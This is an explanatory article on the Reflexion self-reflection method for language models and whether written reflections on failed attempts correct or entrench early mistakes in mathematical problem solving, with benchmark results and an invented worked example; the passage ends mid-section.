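# Reflexion on mathematical problems: how self-reflection can entrench an early mistake, and whether critique prevents it

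## How Reflexion works and how it is applied to mathematics

Reflexion is a method for improving a language model's work on a task through repeated attempts. The model makes an attempt, receives a verdict, writes a short note on what went wrong, and tries again with that note in its prompt. Shinn, Cassano and colleagues introduced the method in *Reflexion* (2023) as a lightweight alternative to reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error but needs many training samples and changes to its internal parameters. Reflexion leaves the parameters unchanged, so the model keeps only a few sentences of English from each failure.

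In *MAR*, Ozer, Wang and colleagues (2025) reran Reflexion on question answering and code, and found that its notes tended to repeat the misconception behind the first failure. They proposed Multi-Agent Reflexion, in which several critics examine the failed attempt and a judge merges their views into one note. Mathematics is a sensible place to test for this problem, since one wrong early step can spoil the rest of a solution and the final answer is easy to mark. However, most of the direct evidence on Reflexion comes from question answering, code and simulated household tasks, so applying it to mathematics relies on inference.

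### What a prompt can change

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each position $t$ it computes a score $z_t[v]$ for every token $v$ in its vocabulary and converts the scores to probabilities. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, write the standard formula as

$$P(x_t = v \mid x_{<t}) = \frac{\exp(z_t[v])}{\sum_{v'} \exp(z_t[v'])}$$

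Here $x_{<t}$ is all the text before position $t$ (the instructions, the problem, any notes, and the answer so far). The scores depend on that text and on the model's weights, which are numbers learned in training. The weights don't change between attempts, so attempts can differ only because the text differs or because the software samples randomly from the probabilities.

Suppose a shop raises a price of 50 euros by 20% and then cuts the new price by 20%, and a model is asked for the final price. A model that lets the two percentages cancel will answer 50. Adding the sentence "the cut applies to the raised price of 60" to the prompt makes the continuation "60 × 0.8 = 48" far more probable, and removing the sentence restores the old probabilities. A note that blames a slip in the subtraction would also change the probabilities, but it wouldn't help. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue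 more generally in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that feedback is part of the prompt and can lead a model away from a good answer as well as towards one.

Researchers call this kind of adaptation in-context learning. The program around the model, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls a harness, builds each prompt and keeps track of what happened before. Reflexion's memory is therefore text stored outside the model. The model's weights stay the same from one problem to the next, however many attempts it needs. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) sorts methods by how long verbal feedback lasts. Feedback in a prompt can redirect one episode, while feedback used in training changes all later behaviour.

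### The loop, step by step

Shinn and colleagues divide Reflexion into three components: an Actor that attempts the task, an Evaluator that judges the attempt, and a Self-Reflection model that reads a failed attempt and writes a note about it. The same language model can serve as both the Actor and the Self-Reflection model, with different instructions for each role. The Evaluator does not have to be a model.

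One complete attempt is a trial, and the record it leaves is a trajectory. For an agent in a simulated house the trajectory is a list of actions and observations; for a mathematics problem it is the written solution with its final answer. Call the problem $x$, the trajectory of trial $t$ $\tau_t$, the verdict $r_t$, the reflection $s_t$ and the reflective memory $m_t$, which starts empty. In lightly simplified notation, a failed trial and its successor run as follows:

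1. The Actor writes a solution: $\tau_t \sim M_a(\cdot \mid x, m_t)$
2. The Evaluator scores it: $r_t = M_e(\tau_t)$
3. The Self-Reflection model explains the failure: $s_t \sim M_{sr}(\cdot \mid x, \tau_t, r_t, m_t)$
4. The harness updates the memory: $m_{t+1} = \text{the last } \Omega \text{ entries of } (m_t, s_t)$
5. The Actor starts again: $\tau_{t+1} \sim M_a(\cdot \mid x, m_{t+1})$

The sign $\sim$ means that the model samples text given what is to the right of the bar. The verdict is often binary feedback, only right or wrong. Shinn and colleagues expect the reflection to "amplify" this signal into advice, so the model must work out for itself where the trajectory went wrong.

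The limit $\Omega$ is usually between one and three, because the reflections have to fit in the model's context window. Each new reflection replaces the last when $\Omega = 1$, while the fourth replaces the first when $\Omega = 3$. A mistaken reflection is therefore soon dropped, but a later one may restate it. Step 3 makes this easy because the Self-Reflection model reads the old reflections while writing the new one.

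The loop ends when the Evaluator passes a trial or the trials run out. (The printed pseudocode joins these conditions in a way that, read literally, would keep the loop running after a success. The text around it is clear.)

A reflection can contain both a diagnosis of the error and the solution, as an example from the original paper shows. The question asked for a series of battles in the American Revolutionary War, and the model answered with a single one, the Battle of White Plains. After being told this was incorrect, the model wrote that the question had asked for a series and that it should have named the New York and New Jersey campaign. It gave that answer in the second trial, which required little further work.

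The Evaluator differed from task to task:

| Task | What the model had to do | What judged a trial | Reflections kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Answer questions that draw on several Wikipedia articles | Exact match with the known answer | 3 |
| ALFWorld | Carry out household chores in a text simulation | A hand-written rule, or a language model's classification | 3 |
| HumanEval, MBPP, LeetcodeHardGym | Write short programs | Up to six unit tests that the model itself wrote | 1 |

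In ALFWorld, a crude rule triggered a reflection when the agent repeated an action and got the same response for more than three cycles, or took more than 30 actions. The programming tasks used a more sophisticated check, tests written by the model itself, but its reliability varied widely. On the Python version of MBPP, about 16% of the programs that passed these tests were wrong, against 1.4% on HumanEval.

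The Reflexion paper includes no mathematics benchmark. Its "reasoning" benchmark is HotPotQA, where a wrong answer may come from a failed search or a misread question but seldom comes from a faulty chain of deductions.

### Running the loop on a mathematics problem

Three benchmarks recur in the research. GSM8K consists of grade-school word problems, with 1,319 in its test set. MATH covers high-school and competition mathematics, from prealgebra to number theory, and many researchers use a 500-problem subset called MATH500. AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, has 30 hard competition problems a year.

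The first two leave little room to measure correction in strong models. When Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4 in 2023, it got 95.5% of a 200-question GSM8K sample right on the first attempt. AIME is starting to have the same problem. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) reports 75.8% on recent AIME problems for a base model of only 9 billion parameters. The paper also gives an uncertainty of about 13 to 16 points either way with 59 problems, so small differences on AIME mean very little.

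Anyone setting up a Reflexion loop must first decide how to judge the answers. On a benchmark, the easy choice is to use the answer key. Zhu and colleagues did this when they ran Reflexion on AIME and MATH500. They had the model put its final answer in a marked box and compared it with the key by symbolic equivalence, so that two ways of writing the same number count as equal. They prompted the model to reflect only when the comparison failed. This test is more reliable than HotPotQA's exact match, which Ozer and colleagues found rejected correct answers over punctuation and synonyms. But it checks only the final answer, so a solution that reaches the right number by bad reasoning passes, and one that fails at its final step gets the same verdict as one based on a misreading of the problem.

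An answer key used in this way provides an oracle label. Huang and colleagues list Reflexion among the methods that depend on such labels, and they object that someone who already has the answer has little reason to ask a model for it. The objection is right about deployment, but the labels are still useful in research because they isolate the question of whether a model can repair a solution known to be wrong.

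The label also protects every answer that is already right, and this flatters the method. Let $a$ be the accuracy of the first trial. Let $c$ be the correction rate, the share of wrong answers that a round of revision makes right, and $b$ the breakage rate, the share of right answers that it makes wrong. After one round without a label, accuracy is

$$a' = a + (1-a)\,c - a\,b$$

With an oracle label, the last term is zero because the loop never revises a correct answer. Suppose a model starts at 80% accuracy and, when it revises, corrects a fifth of its wrong answers and breaks a twentieth of its correct ones. Accuracy rises to 84% with the label but stays at 80% without it, because the four points gained are offset by four points lost.

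A model can review its own solution and decide whether to keep it without an answer key or any other outside information. Huang and colleagues call this intrinsic self-correction. It depends on whether the model can recognise its own errors. The loop stops without any reflection if the model accepts a wrong solution, and if it rejects a correct one, it has to explain a mistake that does not exist.

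Tool checks fall between these options. A program can redo the arithmetic, substitute a solution back into an equation, or test a formula on small cases, and its output is reliable for what it checks. Tayal and colleagues warn that a model may still misread the cause of an error that a tool has correctly reported, and that the approach only works in domains where something can be checked. On the price problem, a calculator would confirm that 20 minus 20 is 0, but it would not detect that subtracting was the mistake. Self-written tests have a related weakness because the model chooses what to test, even though the machine runs the tests reliably.

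In the original design, the Self-Reflection model sees the failed trajectory, the verdict and the earlier reflections, without the correct answer. Showing it the answer would make the diagnosis easier, but the reflection could then pass the answer to the next trial. The basic design gives the Actor only the reflections from earlier trials, but in the programming tasks Shinn and colleagues also gave it the previous program and the test results. This choice matters for mathematics because a full wrong solution adds a lot of text to the prompt that leads to the wrong number.

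Stopping rules also differ. On HotPotQA, Shinn and colleagues let the agent retry until it had failed three times in a row on a question. Huang and colleagues allowed at most two rounds of revision. The limit mostly affects compute when an answer key is available, but it also affects accuracy when the model judges its own answers. *Training-Free Inference-Time Self-Reflection and Cost-Bounded Early Stopping for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that loops of fixed depth keep revising answers that were already correct or, if they stop too early, confirm wrong ones.

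### Neighbouring methods

Self-Refine is the method most easily confused with Reflexion. In Self-Refine, a model writes a draft, comments on it, and revises the same draft using the comments, for as many rounds as the user wants. In Reflexion, the model finishes a trial, receives a verdict, stores the lesson and starts afresh. Shinn and colleagues list the binary reward and the memory among the features that Self-Refine lacks. On a single mathematics problem, the two methods can be hard to tell apart. Huang and colleagues tested self-correction with three prompts (answer the question, review the answer, answer again with the feedback), a pattern they took partly from the Reflexion paper. With one round and no outside verdict, their procedure is very close to Self-Refine.

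Plain retrying keeps the verdict on each attempt but drops the reflection, and it can still raise the solve rate substantially. If each independent attempt has a probability $p$ of being right, then at least one of $k$ attempts is right with probability $1-(1-p)^k$. A model that solves a problem 30% of the time will solve it within four attempts about 76% of the time without learning from its failures, and an answer key identifies the correct attempt. To show that reflection helps, an experiment therefore has to compare Reflexion with the same number of plain retries. Shinn and colleagues ran such a baseline, in which the agent started again without reflecting.

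Majority voting needs no verdict at all. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, sample $m$ solutions separately, discard the reasoning, and keep the commonest final answer:

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when solution $i$ ends in answer $a$ and 0 otherwise. If five attempts at the price problem give 48, 50, 48, 60 and 48, the vote returns 48. The method assumes that correct solutions agree with one another more often than wrong ones do. On GSM8K, a vote among 40 samples raised the accuracy of PaLM, a Google model, from 56.5% to 74.4%. Each sample is generated independently, so an error in one cannot spread to the rest. If most of the samples make the same mistake, however, the vote will return the resulting wrong answer.

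In research on reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before answering, "reflection" refers instead to the model checking its work within a single chain. *First Try Matters* (2025) studied these checks in eight reasoning models on five mathematics benchmarks and found that they mostly confirmed an answer the model had already reached. In Reflexion, the model writes its reflection after a trial has ended and been judged a failure, so it has at least been told that something is wrong.

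## The case that reflecting on failures corrects them

The case for Reflexion is that a failed attempt contains much more information than the fact that it failed, and that a model can recover some of that information by rereading the attempt. Shinn and colleagues describe the reflection as a "semantic" gradient signal. In ordinary training, a gradient shows how to adjust each parameter to reduce the error. A reflection gives similar guidance in words, such as "apply the second percentage to the new price".

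The hard part is working out which of many steps caused the failure, a problem called credit assignment. In a long trajectory, one bad action can spoil everything after it, even if each later action was reasonable given what came before. Shinn and colleagues expect the model to trace the failure back to that action, name a better one, and store the lesson. In the price problem, the model should identify the error as the step that takes 20% of 50 euros instead of 60, not the subtraction after it.

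Finding an error may be much easier than finding a solution. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) bases a theory of reflection on this difference. The theory requires only that the model identify the first step at which its reasoning left every correct path. The model may often miss that step, as long as it can identify it reliably after encountering the same failure repeatedly.

A simplified calculation shows how much this could save. Suppose a solution has $n$ steps, and the model gets each one right with probability $q$, independently of the others. Fresh attempts then succeed with probability $q^n$, so the model needs $1/q^n$ of them on average. If a reflection always marks the first wrong step, and the next attempt keeps everything before it, the average falls to

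$$1 + n\,\frac{1-q}{q}$$

With $q = 0.8$, a ten-step problem takes 3.5 attempts on average instead of 9.3, and a twenty-step problem takes 6 instead of about 87. However, the assumptions are generous. In Reflexion's basic design the Actor doesn't see its failed solution, so the reflection would have to include the correct steps as well as identify the wrong one. A model that misunderstands a step will also tend to repeat the mistake, even if the reflection locates it precisely.

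*BenchTrace* (2026) provides some evidence on that last point from agent tasks outside mathematics. It distinguishes between noticing the failure, locating the step where it occurred, and diagnosing the cause. Agents that did all three correctly were significantly better at avoiding the same failure later. Locating the step without correctly diagnosing the cause was associated with worse avoidance. A useful reflection therefore has to explain the error, which is more than the theory requires of the model.

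### The experiments of 2023

Shinn and colleagues used GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so their scores are out of date. Their experimental designs still matter because they show what evidence the method's reputation is based on.

In ALFWorld, the agent completed 130 of 134 household tasks within 12 trials when it wrote reflections. Its success rate was 22 percentage points higher than when it restarted without reflections, and without them it stopped improving between the sixth and seventh trials. The agent had the same number of trials either way, so extra attempts alone can't explain the difference.

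One published example shows where some of the gain came from. The agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It took the mug from desk 1, where the lamp also stood, then went to desk 2 and tried to use a lamp that wasn't there. In its reflection, the agent blamed the order of its search, which is a doubtful diagnosis, but it also recorded that the lamp was on desk 1. In the second trial it went to desk 1, picked up the mug and switched on the lamp. The reflection worked because it gave the agent a fact about the room. Shinn and colleagues list this ability to search a room thoroughly over several trials as one of two ways memory helps in ALFWorld. The statement of a mathematics problem already contains everything the model needs, so a reflection has to help mainly through its diagnosis of what went wrong.

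HotPotQA is a little closer to mathematics, especially in the version where Shinn and colleagues gave the model the relevant Wikipedia passages, so that it only had to reason. On 100 questions, Reflexion raised GPT-4's accuracy from 68% to 80% with the passages provided, and from 39% to 51% when the agent had to search for them itself. Retries without reflection, at a temperature of 0.7 (a setting that controls how random the choice of each token is), solved none of the questions that the agents had failed at first.

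That zero is surprising, since random sampling should produce a right answer now and then. *VRL-Bench* (Bai, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reran the comparison with a later model, GPT-4o-mini, and did not reproduce the zero. With four retries and no reflections, the agent solved 14 of the 64 questions it had failed. It finished at 50%, against 49% with reflections. On ALFWorld, the agent reached 76.1% after six trials with reflections and 74.6% without. The rerun shows that plain retrying can do far better against reflection than the 2023 results suggest, though it doesn't show that those results were wrong, because the model and set-up differed.

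A second experiment on HotPotQA tested whether the written reflection adds anything to a record of the failure. Shinn and colleagues first gave the model its most recent trajectory before it tried again. They then added a reflection, which improved accuracy by a further 8 percentage points. This is one of the more useful results for mathematics, because it separates the effect of explaining a failure from that of seeing it. However, the experiment used 100 questions, and the model had access to the passages throughout.

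The best-known result is on code. The table below compares GPT-4, which wrote each program once, with Reflexion, which could revise its program after running tests it had written.

| Benchmark | GPT-4, one attempt | Reflexion |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, Python | 80.1% | 91.0% |
| HumanEval, Rust (50 hardest problems) | 60.0% | 68.0% |
| MBPP, Python | 80.1% | 77.1% |
| MBPP, Rust | 70.9% | 75.4% |
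| LeetcodeHardGym, Python (40 problems) | 7.5% | 15.0% |

The 91% was a record at the time. But the baseline had one attempt and no tests, so the gap combines the effects of testing, retrying and reflecting. Shinn and colleagues separated these effects on the 50 Rust problems. With tests but no written reflection, the model stayed at 60%, the same as with a single attempt. It was given the failed tests, but its repairs did not fix the errors they exposed. Adding the reflection raised the score to 68%. This supports the central claim that a model makes better use of a failure after writing down its cause, though the difference is only four problems.

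### The limits that Shinn and colleagues reported

In the same experiment's fourth condition, the model reflected but had no tests. Accuracy fell to 52%, 8 points below a single attempt. Without tests, the model couldn't detect when a program was already correct, so it kept editing and broke working code. In the earlier formula, the breakage rate outweighed the correction rate. The case for Reflexion therefore depends on an evaluator that can detect a correct program, so that the model stops editing it.

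MBPP in Python shows the effect of a weak evaluator. Reflexion scored 3 points below plain GPT-4, which Shinn and colleagues attributed to the many wrong programs that passed the self-written tests. They considered tests that reject correct programs less harmful, since the model may identify the test as faulty while reflecting and leave the program unchanged.

The method also needs a capable model. Starchat-beta, a small open model, scored 26% on HumanEval both with and without Reflexion. Shinn and colleagues concluded that the ability to specify self-corrections emerges in larger, stronger models. By that reasoning, the method should have improved as models did.

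Reflexion showed a different weakness on WebShop, a simulated shopping site where the agent had to find and buy products to match 100 customer requests. After four trials, the agent showed no sign of improvement and had not written helpful reflections. Shinn and colleagues stopped the experiment and argued that Reflexion can't solve tasks that need a lot of diversity and exploration. They warned more generally that it may settle into "non-optimal local minima", solutions that small changes can't improve. On a mathematics problem, the equivalent would be a poor choice of method. A model that uses the wrong formula for a counting problem can improve its algebra over several trials without ever reaching the answer.

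### How much comes from hearing that the answer was wrong

A model asked to reflect on a failure also learns that its first answer was wrong, and knowing that may help by itself. Renze and Guven (2024), in *Self-Reflection in LLM Agents*, measured the effect of this knowledge separately from that of the reflection. They gave nine models 100 multiple-choice questions from each of ten exams. Two of the exams, AQUA-RAT (algebra word problems) and SAT-Math, were mathematical. Each model then retried the questions it had failed. One version told the model only that its answer was wrong. Other versions added a written reflection, which could be a list of error keywords, general advice, instructions, an explanation of the error or a worked solution.

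The model saw the correct answer while it wrote its reflection, a large advantage that Reflexion doesn't have. Renze and Guven then removed the answer from the text, but they acknowledge that the explanations, instructions and solutions still pointed towards it. The results for GPT-4 were as follows.

| What GPT-4 received before retrying | All ten exams | AQUA-RAT | SAT-Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retry | 78.6% | 79% | 90% |
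| Only the news that it was wrong | 82.7% | 83% | 99% |
| General advice | 84.0% | 87% | 97% |
| An explanation of the error | 87.6% | 86% | 97% |
| A worked solution, answer removed | 92.5% | 88% | 98% |
| All reflections, answer left in | 97.1% | 91% | 99% |

Across all ten exams, GPT-4 gained 9 points when it retried with an explanation and 4.1 points when it was told only that its answer was wrong. On the two mathematical exams, being told this accounted for nearly all of the gain. GPT-4 answered 169 of the 200 questions correctly at first, 182 after being told it was wrong, and 183 after also reading an explanation. On SAT-Math, it scored slightly lower with every kind of written reflection than when it was told only that it was wrong, though by no more than three questions.

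Renze and Guven suggest that a model told its answer was wrong either works more carefully or moves to its second choice. Switching is easy on multiple-choice questions because only a few options remain. Open problems don't list possible answers, so learning only that an answer was wrong might help less there.

The pattern also varied between models. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 81.3% when told only that its answer was wrong and 81.2% when it also had an explanation, while GPT-3.5 rose from 68.6% to 80.2%. Renze and Guven report that every kind of reflection improved significantly on the first attempt, but they retried only wrong answers, so no score could fall. A retry without reflection is a more informative baseline, and on mathematics reflection improved little on it.

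### Results with newer models

Work from 2025 and 2026 still finds gains from written reflection, some of them on tasks where the original method failed. Bai and colleagues compared Reflexion with plain retrying on WebShop and on MiniWoB, a collection of small browser tasks. Both methods continued from the same first trial and had up to six trials in all. Reflexion did better in four of six combinations of model and benchmark. The largest gain was on WebShop, where the method had seemed to fail in 2023. GPT-5.4 nano solved 55% of the WebShop tasks with reflections and 39% without (95% interval for the difference: 8 to 25 points). With GLM-4.7-FlashX, however, reflections lowered the score on both benchmarks, from 50% to 46% on WebShop.

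The strongest recent evidence comes from *DecompGym* (Cheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026), which asked 12 GPT, Claude and Gemini models to write code that solves large optimisation problems with a prescribed algorithm. Of the 972 first attempts, 119 failed. A single retry with reflection repaired 94 of these failures, while a single fresh attempt repaired 67. After ten attempts, reflection had repaired 117 and fresh attempts 110, so reflection mostly reduced the number of attempts needed. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol solved every problem at the first attempt, so reflection was not tested on them.

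In one of these problems, the solver had to cut stock material into ordered lengths using as few pieces as possible. Claude Sonnet 5 found a solution with 87 pieces and declared it optimal. The answer was right, but its program had searched only the cutting patterns it had generated, so the search didn't prove that other patterns couldn't do better. A valid proof would compare 87 with a lower bound, obtained by solving the problem with fractional pieces allowed and rounding up. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated the unsupported claim in all ten independent attempts, so retrying alone can't be relied on to remove a systematic error. With a reflection, the model added the missing comparison on its second attempt.

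Some of the reflections, though, drew on a critique from a separate judge, built on GPT-6 Astra, which had read the program and stated what was wrong with it. After the judge rejected a program in this way, the next attempt with reflection succeeded in 41 of 44 cases. When a solution merely missed the target value, the model received only an instruction to improve, and reflection repaired 25 of 64 such failures. The second situation is much closer to a Reflexion loop on mathematics with binary feedback. If the unproven claims of optimality count as passes, the advantage of reflection after one retry shrinks from 27 problems to 8. Cheng and colleagues also gave the reflecting model its previous program but did not measure how much that contributed.

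For small models, reflection may not help enough to justify the extra text. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) tested code models at several sizes. The models were less likely to reproduce their old program with reflection than with other ways of showing them their own work. But the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 6.1 points lower with reflection than with fresh samples. At 7 billion parameters the two methods tied, but reflection used 2.5 times as many output tokens.

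There is less direct evidence from mathematics. Huang and colleagues found gains on GSM8K when oracle labels controlled the retries. Bensal, Jamil and colleagues (2025), in *Reflect, Retry, Reward*, used Countdown, a puzzle that requires combining three or four given numbers into an equation that reaches a target. A program can check the equation without an answer key, so the evaluator would also be available in real use. After a failure, the model was told only that its answer was wrong, wrote a reflection, and tried once more. The open model Qwen2.5-7B solved 31.7% of the puzzles on the first attempt and 38.0% after the retry, correcting about 9% of its failures. The 72-billion-parameter version corrected about the same share. These gains include any improvement that a second attempt without reflection would have produced.

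Bensal and colleagues then trained the smaller models to reflect better, rewarding the text of a reflection whenever the second attempt succeeded. After training, Qwen2.5-7B solved 41.6% of the puzzles at the first attempt and 50.3% after reflecting, so reflection corrected about 15% of its failures. The trained reflections were also shorter and clearer. It seems that much of the weakness lies in how models write reflections by default, and that training can reduce it.

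Other researchers use reflections only during training, so that the finished model answers without them. *SRPO* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) has a model reflect on its finished attempts, then trains it to favour the words that become more probable when the reflection is in its prompt. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 73.3% on AIME 2024. *R3L* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a related method, has the model identify where an attempt went wrong and restart from that point. On GSM8K, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 72.1% with this step and 50.4% without it. The gap fell to about 4 points when the sample-generating copy of the model was updated less often, so much of the larger gap is probably due to the training settings.

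Shi and colleagues also describe a mathematical case in which reflection corrected a misreading. The problem asked how many numbers are divisible by 3 or 5 but not both. The model first counted every number divisible by either, then adjusted the arithmetic without questioning that reading, and in its third attempt abandoned any systematic method. In its reflection, the model identified the misread phrase and recommended counting two separate groups, and the next attempt succeeded. Among the numbers up to 30, for example, 8 are divisible only by 3 and 4 only by 5, which gives 12, whereas the misreading gives 14.

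Most retries on mathematics did not produce such recoveries. During training on competition-style problems, a 7-billion-parameter model's retries improved on its first attempt 27% of the time, compared with 74% on ALFWorld. Late in training on ALFWorld, the same model succeeded in 85% of retries when it had correctly located the failure and in 43% when it had not. Shi and colleagues attribute this difference to the diagnosis, but some failures may be easier both to diagnose and to repair. They did not report the same breakdown for mathematics.

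## The case that reflection entrenches the first mistake

In Reflexion, the model that made a mistake usually also diagnoses it. Critics expect it to miss the real cause often. They argue that reflection then makes matters worse, because the wrong diagnosis is stored and added to the prompt for later attempts, whereas a plain retry would start without it. Ozer and colleagues saw this pattern in Reflexion's failure logs, but not on mathematics. The case for expecting it there combines a causal argument with experiments that each test part of that argument.

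### How an error could survive the loop

The argument describes a chain of five events:

1. The model's first solution contains a misconception, such as a false rule about percentages.
2. The evaluator reports that the answer is wrong, but not where the error lies.
3. The model looks for the error, takes the misconception for a fact, and blames something else.
4. The harness stores this diagnosis and adds it to the next prompt.
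5. The model follows the diagnosis, keeps the misconception and fails again. It then writes another reflection with the old one in view.

The chain breaks if any of these events doesn't happen. For instance, many wrong answers come from slips rather than misconceptions. A model that miscopies a number in one attempt will probably copy it correctly in the next, whatever the note in its prompt says. A misconception, however, makes the same wrong step likely in every attempt.

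Better feedback could prevent the wrong diagnosis. A critique could identify the faulty step, and a tool could sometimes show that a particular line fails. Even a verdict of "incorrect" rules out the answer just given. If every step looks right but the answer is wrong, one of the steps must depend on a false assumption, and a careful model could check them one at a time. The model also samples its reflections, so a second diagnosis may find an error the first one missed.

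A wrong note may do no damage, because the harness could discard notes that haven't led to a success, or the model may solve the problem despite the bad advice. Advice such as "be more careful" probably makes little difference. A note that states the misconception as a fact is more dangerous, and Tayal and colleagues warn that poor memories of this kind carry mistakes into later episodes.

It helps to distinguish an error that merely persists from one that the loop entrenches. Let $d_k$ be the probability that the $k$-th reflection misses the misconception, given that all the earlier ones missed it. Suppose that a missed misconception always returns and a recognised one never does. The error then survives $K$ reflections with probability

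$$S_K = d_1 \times d_2 \times \cdots \times d_K$$

In an invented example, each reflection has a 70% chance of missing the misconception, so the error remains after three reflections in about 34% of cases. If the earlier notes make the misconception harder to see, and the miss rate rises from 70% to 85% and then 95%, the error remains in about 57% of cases. To show that reflection makes the error harder to escape, critics need evidence that the notes raise the miss rate, since a high rate alone explains only why reflection fails to help.

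### A worked example

This invented example reverses the earlier price problem. A shop raises a price by 20%, then cuts the new price by 20%, to 96 euros. What was the original price?

The answer is 100 euros, since 100 rises to 120, and taking off a fifth of 120, which is 24, leaves 96. A model that treats the two changes as cancelling out will answer 96. Three trials might go as follows, with the evaluator returning only "incorrect" after each.

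| Trial | The model's solution | Its reflection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A 20% rise and a 20% fall cancel, so the original price was 96. | I answered without showing my calculation. Next time I should work out both percentages carefully. |
| 2 | 20% of 96 is 19.20. Then 96 + 19.20 = 115.20, and 115.20 − 19.20 = 96. The original price was 96. | The arithmetic is right, and the rise and fall are equal. The format must be wrong, so I should give two decimal places and the currency. |
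| 3 | The rise and fall are both 19.20 euros, so the original price was 96.00 euros. | The changes are equal, so the original and final prices are the same. I should check whether the question wants a rounded price. |

The first reflection gives sensible advice, and the model follows it in the second trial but carefully calculates the wrong quantity. The second reflection does more harm because it records the misconception as something the model has verified, and the third trial starts from that claim. Keeping only the latest reflection wouldn't help here, since the last two both contain the false claim.

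To expose the error, the model has to put its answer back into the problem. If the original price was 96, the rise brings it to 115.20. The 20% cut then takes off 23.04, leaving 92.16. The final price in the problem is 96, so the answer is wrong. The check also shows that the two changes don't cancel, because the cut is larger than the rise. Together they multiply any price by 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96, so the original price was 96 / 0.96 = 100.

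The second trial looks a lot like this check. The model reached 115.20 and then subtracted 19.20 instead of 23.04, so its answer seemed to pass. A check can confirm a wrong answer if the model repeats the same misconception while checking.

Current models would solve this problem easily. The example only shows how the chain could work, and says nothing about how often it happens.

### Degeneration of thought

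Liang, He and colleagues (2023) named the general problem "degeneration of thought" in *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*. By their definition, a model that has become confident in an answer is "unable to generate novel thoughts later through self-reflection", even if the answer is wrong. They suggested three causes, taken largely from writing about human reflection: biases learned in training, resistance to changing a position, and a lack of outside feedback.

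To demonstrate the effect, they made a model reflect for five rounds before it gave a final answer, and marked by hand whether it disagreed with its previous position in each round. It seldom did. According to the first version of the paper, they measured this on examples that the model had initially got wrong, so a change of position would have been welcome. They compared this with a debate between two copies of a model, which disagreed far more often. However, they had prompted one debater to disagree, so that part of the comparison isn't very informative. Changes of position are also only a rough measure of whether the model had new ideas.

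Their arithmetic test is more useful. It has 200 questions designed so that the obvious answer is wrong. One asks for Alice's average speed when she walks up a hill at 1 metre per second and down at 3. The obvious answer is 2, but the climb takes three times as long as the descent, so the average is 1.5. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was weaker than GPT-4 even then, answered the questions using several methods.

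| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, direct answer | 26.0% |
| With a prompt to think step by step | 28.0% |
| With majority voting | 29.5% |
| With self-reflection | 27.5% |
| With debate | 37.0% |
| GPT-4, direct answer | 51.0% |

Self-reflection solved three more questions than the direct method. It solved one fewer than step-by-step prompting and used 1.83 times as many tokens. It made just as little difference on ordinary mathematics, where accuracy rose from 70.2% with step-by-step prompting to 70.8% with self-reflection on GSM8K, and from 87.3% to 87.6% on AddSub, a set of addition and subtraction problems.

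One published example resembles the invented price problem. A circle rolls once around the outside of another circle with three times its radius, and the problem is to find how many times it turns. The model divided the larger circumference by the smaller and answered 3. In its reflection, it wrote that it understood the problem, had used the correct formula, had calculated correctly and was confident in the answer. The right answer is 4. The centre of the small circle travels around a circle with four times the small circle's radius, so its path is four small circumferences long. The model had checked its calculation but not whether it was calculating the right distance.

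The method that Liang and colleagues call self-reflection uses only part of the Reflexion loop, although they cite the Reflexion paper for it. Their model revised its answer until it judged the answer satisfactory, and no evaluator told it that the answer was wrong. In Reflexion with an answer key, the evaluator would have rejected the answer 3 and forced another attempt. The experiment therefore shows that a model will often accept its own wrong answer on counter-intuitive problems, but not that it would keep the same misconception after being told the answer was wrong.

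Later work cast doubt on debate as a remedy. *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) tested five debate methods on nine benchmarks with four models and found that the methods did not reliably beat step-by-step prompting or majority voting, even when they used more computation. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) attributes part of the problem to agents' difficulty resisting persuasive but incorrect reasoning. At the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, Liu, Cao and colleagues argued that debaters who reason by the same methods share a "fixed mental set", even when they have different personas. If so, a debate among copies of one model could get stuck on a mistake just as a single copy can.

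### Why a model might miss its own misconception

The most common explanation is that a model checks a solution with the same knowledge it used to write it. Han, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Cognitive Mapping of Learning by Thinking Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, describe this as an identity of generator and monitor. They argue that in people, the processes that monitor a response are at least partly separate from those that produce it. When a language model reflects, the same parameters do both, so the monitor shares the generator's errors and blind spots.

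Proponents of this view expect an early error to spread because the critic accepts its premises. They also expect further rounds of reflection to make the model more confident in the error. They point out that a model's explanation may not describe what led to its answer. In earlier experiments they cite, models often followed a hint planted in the prompt without mentioning it in their reasoning. A reflection could likewise convincingly explain an error unrelated to the failure.

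The paper is theoretical and contains no new experiments. It also gives some reason to expect Reflexion to work. Han and colleagues predict that reflection will help more when a model has a signal from outside itself, and an answer key provides one. Their argument casts doubt on the diagnosis of what went wrong, which still comes from the model, but not on the answer key's verdict about whether the answer is correct.

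The weak point is the step from shared parameters to shared blind spots. A model might recognise an error in one prompt and miss it in another. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested this directly. He took a solution containing an error and placed it either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished response. Everything else stayed the same. He then measured how often the model still reached the right answer, and defined the blind spot as

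$$1 - \frac{P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{error in the model's own response})}{P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{error in the user's message})}$$

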